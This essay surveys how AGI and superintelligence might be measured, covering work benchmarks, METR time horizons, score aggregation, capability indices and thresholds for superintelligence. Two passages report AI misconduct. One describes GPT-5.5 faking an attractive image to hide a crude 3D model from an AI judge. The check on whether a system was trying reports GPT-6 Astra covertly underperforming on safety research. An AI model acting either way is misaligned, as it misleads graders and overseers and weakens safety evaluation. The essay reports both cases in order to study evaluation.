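In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps several competing models of cause and effect. It looks for an experiment for which their predictions differ, records each prediction, and then revises the models that were wrong. It rejects a revision that explains the new result but contradicts earlier ones. The researchers tested the system in simulated worlds with unusual physical laws, where remembering textbook physics is less useful.

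| Model | Method | Explanation score | Solved on first attempt | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary agent | 39.8% | 1.9% | 1,045 |
| GPT-5.4 | EvoSCM | 65.3% | 38.1% | 736 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary agent | 51.6% | 7.3% | 2,206 |
| GPT-5.5 | EvoSCM | 75.1% | 56.4% | 1,685 |

These gains are large, but better revision may account for only part of them, because EvoSCM considers more hypotheses and chooses its experiments differently.

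People may also build explicit models when they revise a judgement. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues asked people to judge athletes and predict results from short descriptions, some with unexpected details that other participants had supplied. A system in which a language model wrote a small probability program to do the updating matched people's judgements better than a language model alone. A closer match to people's judgements does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

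Ríos-García and colleagues attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the harness, which seems to conflict with the gains from EvoSCM. But they compared two ordinary harnesses that differed mainly in how the agent called its tools. Neither made the agent keep a record of its hypotheses, so their result doesn't rule out a large effect from a harness that does.

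Results with the harness in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* still depended on the model. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them. The weaker GPT-5.4 mini proposed an average of 6.7 and left about a third unresolved. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations, but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

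## Testing systems on real work

An employer usually cares more about whether a system gets the work done than about how it revises its beliefs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by this standard, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed something similar in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs include paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected some colleagues to call the test far too hard, and replied that humans do all of those jobs.

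Nilsson counts jobs and OpenAI counts economic value, so they can rate the same system differently. In a town with 90 cleaners who earn $30,000 each and 10 surgeons who earn $400,000 each, a robot that can only do surgery covers 10% of the jobs but 60% of the value, measured by wages. If the robot then makes surgery 90% cheaper, its share of the value falls to 13%, although it operates as well as before. A tester can avoid this drop by fixing the list of jobs and using the wages of a stated year.

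### The Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's definition of AGI once had financial consequences, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over time. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this applied in addition to the requirement to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

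Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company with a mediocre model could earn $100 billion if it had no competitors, while one with a far better model might not if rivals sold something similar at cost. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone might have had to judge a profit forecast.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide.

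The contract no longer depends on whether AGI has arrived. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032. The announced terms mention neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone, so the agreement no longer gives anyone the job of deciding whether AGI has arrived.

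### Comparing finished work with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by OpenAI, comes close to testing for AGI as the company defines it. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, including healthcare, manufacturing and real estate. The occupations are those with the highest total wages in each sector, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

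*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote. The model gets a price list, has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and produces a spreadsheet. An expert in the occupation then ranks the model's work against a human professional's without being told which is which.

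The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Later reports give 83% for GPT-5.4 (AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test*) and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 (*LLM Benchmark Watch* (2026)). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch material for Astra, which is odd because the company defines AGI by economic value.

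Two equally good experts would each win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, so the newer models are well past parity on these tasks. That doesn't mean they can do 85% of jobs. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. It may be a mistake to hire an accountant who occasionally invents a figure, even if their spreadsheets are usually better than a colleague's.

The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they sometimes had clues about who did the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and layout. Clients do care about layout, but formatting can affect a score meant to measure professional judgement.

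The larger problem is that the benchmark covers only part of real work. Each task includes all the necessary context, its requirements never change partway through, and it ends with a single submission. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context. The benchmark also excludes physical work and tasks that require proprietary software or talking to other people.

### Whole freelance projects

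*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that people had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240, such as animating an advertisement, designing a ring or drawing a floor plan. These projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

Three evaluators compare the system's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the system's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the system's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Some failures were basic, such as submitting an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

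By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The harness improved along with the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Longer time limits can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the team extended them.

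GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals on about 85% of GDPval comparisons but on only 6% of freelance projects. The freelance projects are longer and mostly visual, whereas GDPval tasks more often involve research and writing. Both tests are meant to measure valuable work, but a system can look better than most professionals or nearly useless depending on which one is used.

Weighting projects by price also changes the ranking. In the first round, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's completed projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858.

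The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could reliably recognise a success, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

An AI judge graded the work less accurately than human judges did. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Detecting this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI judges are weak at operating that kind of software. The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

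### The length of task a system can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

METR first has skilled people attempt each task. As emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Models then attempt the same tasks, and a curve relates their success to task length. One way to write the curve is

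p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks at each of five lengths.

| Human time | Tasks solved | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 of 30 | 80% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 19 of 30 | 63% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 17 of 30 | 57% | 50% |
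| 2 hours | 9 of 30 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6 of 30 | 20% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 1 hour and b = 1, so the time horizon is one hour. The model solved 57% of the one-hour tasks, but the curve gives 50% for them because it is fitted to all 150 results. For an 80% success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of 15 minutes.

On METR's original tasks, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of four months.

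Those doublings may not all represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

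The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because doubling every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, though a bias that grew with task length could still distort it.

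Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. METR stopped its human testers after eight hours and estimated the completion times of tasks that nobody finished. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them were estimated to take people eight hours or more.

The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

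METR's time horizon is useful for software, but it isn't a general scale of ability, because it makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in its freelance projects, where success stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. A skilled person can quickly transcribe music that a model can't transcribe at all, while a model may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours.

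### How uneven the results are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on several other work benchmarks, including OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam for computer use and AutomationBench for professional work.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

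These percentages aren't on a common scale. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. Comparing models on the same benchmark is safer. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is small on OSWorld and large on AutomationBench, so the size of the advance depends heavily on the test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, looked at work inside the company. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

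By METR's convention, this would put the agents' horizon on OpenAI's research tasks at very roughly three hours. If o3's horizon of nearly two hours had doubled every four months after its release in April 2025, it would have reached about 40 hours by October 2026. The comparison is crude because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a horizon measured on a test suite may not carry over to everyday research. The 46% covers only the tasks that staff handed to the agents, not all research.

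### Two broader tests

The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. Unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, it checks whether a system can learn a job. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional. The candidate has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

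Andrew Ng's version of the Turing test keeps the original's best feature, a judge who can ask for anything without warning, but doesn't require the system to pose as a person. Developers can't tune a system to a task they haven't seen. Several days of training and feedback would also expose a system that forgets earlier sessions, unless the system keeps good notes.

The proposal doesn't specify how many jobs a system must pass or who chooses them, so it lacks the stated mix of tasks that Majumdar asks for. An organiser could fill these gaps by drawing jobs at random from a published list of occupations, hiring a separate judge for each, and setting the pass rate in advance. Even then, the test would cover only jobs that people can do remotely.

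AGI Society reports that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks in advance and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

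Three of the ten tasks require exceptional achievement: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system that could do only the other seven would fail the test. Hardly any person could pass, so failing doesn't show that a system is below human level. Passing would be impressive evidence of breadth, but the tasks are known years in advance, so developers could build systems specifically to do them.

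### Weighing work as the criterion

Work benchmarks probably predict usefulness better than puzzles do, because they more closely resemble the work a system will be used for. A company that wants to automate its office should care more about Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench than its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to track real usefulness, but mainly for isolated tasks. They think systems with very high scores would not replace whole professions, and that people would plan, delegate and check the work, much as programmers already do with coding agents. Nobody has yet shown how closely any of these scores predicts how much money a system will earn or save.

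Counting the work that machines do would be more direct, but the count would also depend on factors other than ability. For example, a law may require a licensed pharmacist to approve a prescription however good the software is. Patwardhan and colleagues test ability instead of waiting for adoption because, they note, electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

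"Economically valuable" is also an odd boundary for intelligence. Childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does, because the parent isn't paid. Physical work is paid, and Nilsson included plenty of it, but the main benchmarks leave it out. A system that topped all of them would have shown that it can do a lot of paid computer work, which is less than OpenAI's charter requires and much less than Nilsson wanted.

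The most serious objection is that a collection of narrow skills could meet the criterion. A developer could train 44 separate programs, one for each GDPval occupation, and put them behind a single chat window. The combined system might beat professionals at most of the tasks but fail at work from an occupation outside the 44.

Mazeika and colleagues think a system that can do all current remote work could probably also do the new jobs people move into. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next, whereas today's AI models have general skills that should carry over to new work. They add the condition that the system must not be overfitted, meaning tuned only to the jobs in the test. A benchmark of familiar jobs can't rule out overfitting by itself.

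*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 more tasks, covering 36 occupations missing from GDPval. If a system beat experts in GDPval's 44 occupations but did much worse in the new ones, even after allowing for the new tasks being longer, its developers had probably prepared it for the test. Similar results in both would be evidence that its skills transfer, though a tester would still need something like Andrew Ng's training period to find out whether it can learn a job it doesn't already know.

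## Combining scores and checking what they mean

Testing a system on many jobs or abilities produces a list of scores, but people usually want one number. The rule for combining the scores can decide which of two systems looks more generally intelligent, so it is part of the criterion. Suppose one system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, while another scores 70% on all ten. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 81% for the first system and 70% for the second. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero for the first and 70% for the second.

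### When a strength can make up for a weakness

The arithmetic mean lets a strength in one ability offset a weakness in another. Sometimes that is reasonable, since a tour company can send a guide who speaks excellent Spanish but no French to Spanish-speaking groups. But a pilot's skill at take-off can't make up for an inability to land.

How the two systems compare depends largely on how many abilities a typical job needs. Suppose each score is the chance of getting one step right, each step needs a different ability, and all ten abilities are equally likely to come up. The two systems then complete the following shares of jobs.

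| Abilities each job needs | 90% on nine, zero on one | 70% on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 49% |
| 5 | 30% | 17% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 2.8% |

The uneven system stays ahead until a job needs nine of the ten abilities, so a score of zero would badly understate its usefulness. But in practice, some abilities are needed far more often than others. If the missing one is long-term memory and every job lasts for weeks, the uneven system fails them all. A tester needs to know how often the intended work requires the weak ability, and whether a tool such as a notebook can supply it.

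*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates the question of whether a high score can offset a low one from the question of whether the scores share a scale. Converting a law score and a mathematics score to percentages doesn't make five points in one worth five points in the other. Equal weights can also have unequal effects. If models score between 85% and 90% on law and between 10% and 90% on mathematics, their ranking will depend almost entirely on mathematics.

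### Proposals to penalise uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers a whole family of means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, so that the score doesn't depend on a single choice of p. The table shows this calculation for the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models.

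| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. The table shows 16% only because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. A replacement a thousand times smaller would lower the 16% to 8%. The average over p depends much less on the replacement value.

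The penalty also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning overall but zero for adaptation, one of the five parts of that ability. When Fourati takes a geometric mean of the parts, the 70% falls to 19% with the original weights and to 5% with equal ones. If a tester divides abilities finely enough, both people and machines will probably score zero on some part.

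Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that it is close to the 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence because harder puzzles would have lowered those scores even if GPT-5 stayed the same.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any of its scales makes the total zero. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) weights each kind of task by how much of the user's work it makes up. If a system scores 90%, 90% and 30% on three kinds of task, its plain average is 70%, but its weighted average is 42% if the third kind makes up 80% of the work. When nobody knows the right weights, the paper suggests a "jaggedness penalty" instead.

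Weighting by use seems the best of these rules for predicting how reliable users will find a system. It is less suited to judging generality, because people soon stop asking a system for things it can't do, so those tasks lose weight. For a claim of general intelligence, it is safest to report the full profile with the arithmetic mean and the lowest score.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

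All these rules assume that every system took the same tests. Often they didn't, and 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. One common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

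C is the test-taker's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is 150, difficulty is 145.4 and the slope is 0.21, then α(C − D) = 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and the chance is 72%. With a slope of 0.08, it would be 59%.

The research group Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but treats a whole benchmark as one question, so P is the expected score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks.

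Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second, which makes the second ten points harder. Model B takes only the first, model C takes only the second, and both score 73%. B is ten points above A and C is twenty points above A, so C ranks ten points above B even though they got the same percentage and never took the same test. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once and allows for noise.

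The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model's assumptions also determine the size of a point. A rise from 130 to 140 therefore isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. METR's time horizon has a unit that people understand, but Fithian notes that the ECI can combine many more benchmarks because it gives up such a unit.

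The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that the index's scores are meaningful. An earlier version of the index, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Some of this agreement is expected, because newer models tend to score higher on both measures.

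Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than Ho and colleagues' index predicted, and worse on one that involved images. The index also becomes less precise as benchmarks saturate. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which one hypothetical score gives an estimated ability of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% on the same benchmark gives 176 ± 4.

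### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

A single index makes the most sense if one underlying ability drives most of the scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. Researchers have found a factor at least as strong in AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

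Scores can rise together without a common ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading level, running speed and shoe size rise together because all three increase with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* observes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so release date could have the same effect on AI scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and for 77% after the trend over time was removed. Release date therefore explains only part of the pattern.

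Model size is another possible cause, because larger models tend to do better at most things. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between 19 language tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation, and the thesis treats this factor as largely a stand-in for size. However, when the analysis assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line, it found two main factors, which explained 41% and 37%. This happened even without controlling for size, so the single dominant factor came at least partly from assuming a straight line.

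Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they may be good at the same things. Their developers also compete on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics, but this may show only that they can afford to train for both.

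Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Epoch AI found that the general factor accounted for about half the variation in its data. A second, weaker factor distinguished models, mostly Claude models, that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. This slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and that didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the second factor was only borderline significant.

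Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data. A developer could run a better test by training a model on one ability and measuring whether unrelated ones improve. The result matters for any claim of AGI. If scores rise together only because developers train models on many abilities at once, high scores on familiar benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks that nobody trained it for.

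The share of variation that the factor explains may also change over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that it fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. But the 64% figure comes from four models, so one unusual model could have caused much of the drop.

The results also don't show that models' abilities divide up as people's do. Reynolds notes that Ilić and Gignac couldn't interpret the four narrower groups of abilities beneath their general factor. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) finds four different groups: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. It estimates that models have passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge and reasoning but still trail human experts on fluid intelligence, a difference that a single index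 would hide.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They first define generality as average performance across a distribution of tasks. This avoids having to decide whether a hidden ability exists, but someone must still choose the distribution, so the measure needs the stated mix of tasks that Majumdar asks for.

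Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average isn't enough, because one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore plot a system's success rate ψ against task difficulty h, and define its spread S by

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Generality is 1/S. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 4. Both have the same total success, but the first has a generality of 1.22 and the second 0.61. The first is more predictable, because anyone who knows how hard a task is also knows whether the system will solve it.

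The generality measure gives odd results when systems differ in total success. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a generality of 3.46, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a generality of 0.43, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. Generality is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

One argument against intelligence tests is that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This difference shows that puzzle scores are a poor guide to what people like. It is weaker evidence that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for its style.

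### Checking a score

No combined score can be better than the tests behind it. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that many benchmarks rest on contested definitions and few come with uncertainty estimates, so anyone who relies on a score will often have to check it themselves. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Look for contamination. Write new questions to the same design and compare the results. If a system scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on the new ones, it may have seen the published ones in training. The new questions could also just be harder, so people who have seen neither set should try both.

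2. Look for shortcuts by removing the information that the system is supposed to use. The Claude agents that Zhang and Li tested still answered most questions correctly without any data.

3. Change the wording, and compare the answers question by question. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical change in a model's average score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, because gains and losses cancelled out. A system that gives the same wrong answer every time also passes this check, so steadiness alone isn't enough.

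4. Predict performance on new tasks before running them. Reynolds describes legal research tools that their sellers advertised as free of invented material because of how they worked. A later evaluation found such material in more than 17% of queries. The prediction should name the exact system, the kind of task and the error rate that would prove it wrong. It should also cover any human review, since a good model and a good reviewer, each tested separately, may not work well together.

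5. Estimate the uncertainty. A system that gets 80 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%, so a rival with 84 may be no better. That interval reflects only the choice of questions. Burnell and colleagues add the randomness of the system's answers, the quality of the tasks, and doubt about whether the tasks measure the intended ability. Running the test again helps with the first of these but not with the other two.

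6. Ask whether the system was trying. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable.

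A tester who had seen only the 10% would have underestimated what GPT-6 Astra could do. Giving a system the same task with different stated purposes can expose such a gap, but it can't detect a system that holds back equally every time. A low score is therefore only a lower limit on what a system can do. Since it is harder to get a misleadingly high score by holding back, deliberate underperformance mainly weakens claims that a system *lacks* an ability, including claims that it has not reached the threshold for AGI or superintelligence.

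## Deciding where superintelligence begins and testing for it

Even when a score passes all six checks, someone must decide how high it has to be for the system to count as superintelligent. Good and Bostrom put no number on how far a machine must exceed people. Later proposals mostly avoid the need for one by using a stronger opponent for comparison, since a machine that narrowly beats a research institute is further above a typical person than one that narrowly beats a champion.

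### Three places to draw the line

| Threshold | What the system must do | Main difficulty for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual | Outperform every person at nearly everything | The best person may not be in the sample |
| Expert group | Outperform large, well-organised groups of experts at nearly everything | Nobody can assemble such a group for every task |
| No gain from people | Do as well alone as it does with many people helping | Easy tasks or a small test can hide what people add |

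Good's definition and the top level of the grid by Morris and colleagues both compare the machine with the best individual at each task. No human could pass, because the best individual differs from task to task. But some work is beyond any individual, such as designing an airliner, which takes a company of several thousand people. A system that beat the best specialist at every part of the job, but could do only one part at a time, might take decades to finish the design.

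Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large groups of experts, partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. They count the best result such a group could achieve, whether it comes from the whole group, a smaller team or one brilliant member. A system that passes this test therefore also beats the best individual. Under this definition, a superintelligence has to outperform a company, which Bostrom had ruled could not itself be a superintelligence.

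The machine may be a group too. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a tester has to state how many copies are running and what they cost. A model that needs a million copies to outperform an aircraft company still passes, but few people could afford to run it that way.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. No person is an expert in everything, so they think this system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI. It would fail the first threshold in the table because the best human surgeon, for example, would still outperform it at surgery.

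### A research field with 2010 technology

In Genewein and colleagues' version of the expert-group threshold, an ASI should at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. Each group would be roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so it would have about a year to do the group's ten years of work.

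The date is fixed because better tools and education make people more capable, which would otherwise raise the threshold every year. In the extreme case, a group of experts could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI themselves and asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever be far ahead of them. Genewein and colleagues judge that the group could not build one in ten years with 2010 technology. A fixed date also stops anyone from moving the threshold after a system has reached it.

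With a fixed date, nobody can run the comparison. Experts in 2026 can't forget what they have learned since 2010, and no tester can hire 30,000 of them for a decade. Some tasks also have no clear 2010 version, such as repairing a program written last month in a language created after 2010.

Past research can serve as a rough substitute. If a large research field worked on a problem from 2010 to 2020 and failed, using technology that improved throughout, a group limited to 2010 technology might well have failed too. If a machine then solved the problem in a year, that would be some evidence that it had outperformed such a group. The evidence would be limited because researchers usually divide their attention among many problems, and thousands of experts who coordinated on one might have done better. It would also cover only one problem, while the definition requires success at virtually all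 tasks.

### When people have nothing to add

The third threshold, which Genewein and colleagues call "human obsolescence", compares how well a system performs alone with how well it performs with human help. Suppose a system working alone finds a usable design for 60 out of 100 machine parts, and finds 75 when a large team of engineers helps. People still improve the result, so the system is below the threshold. If it found 75 with or without the engineers, it would have reached the threshold, at least for machine parts.

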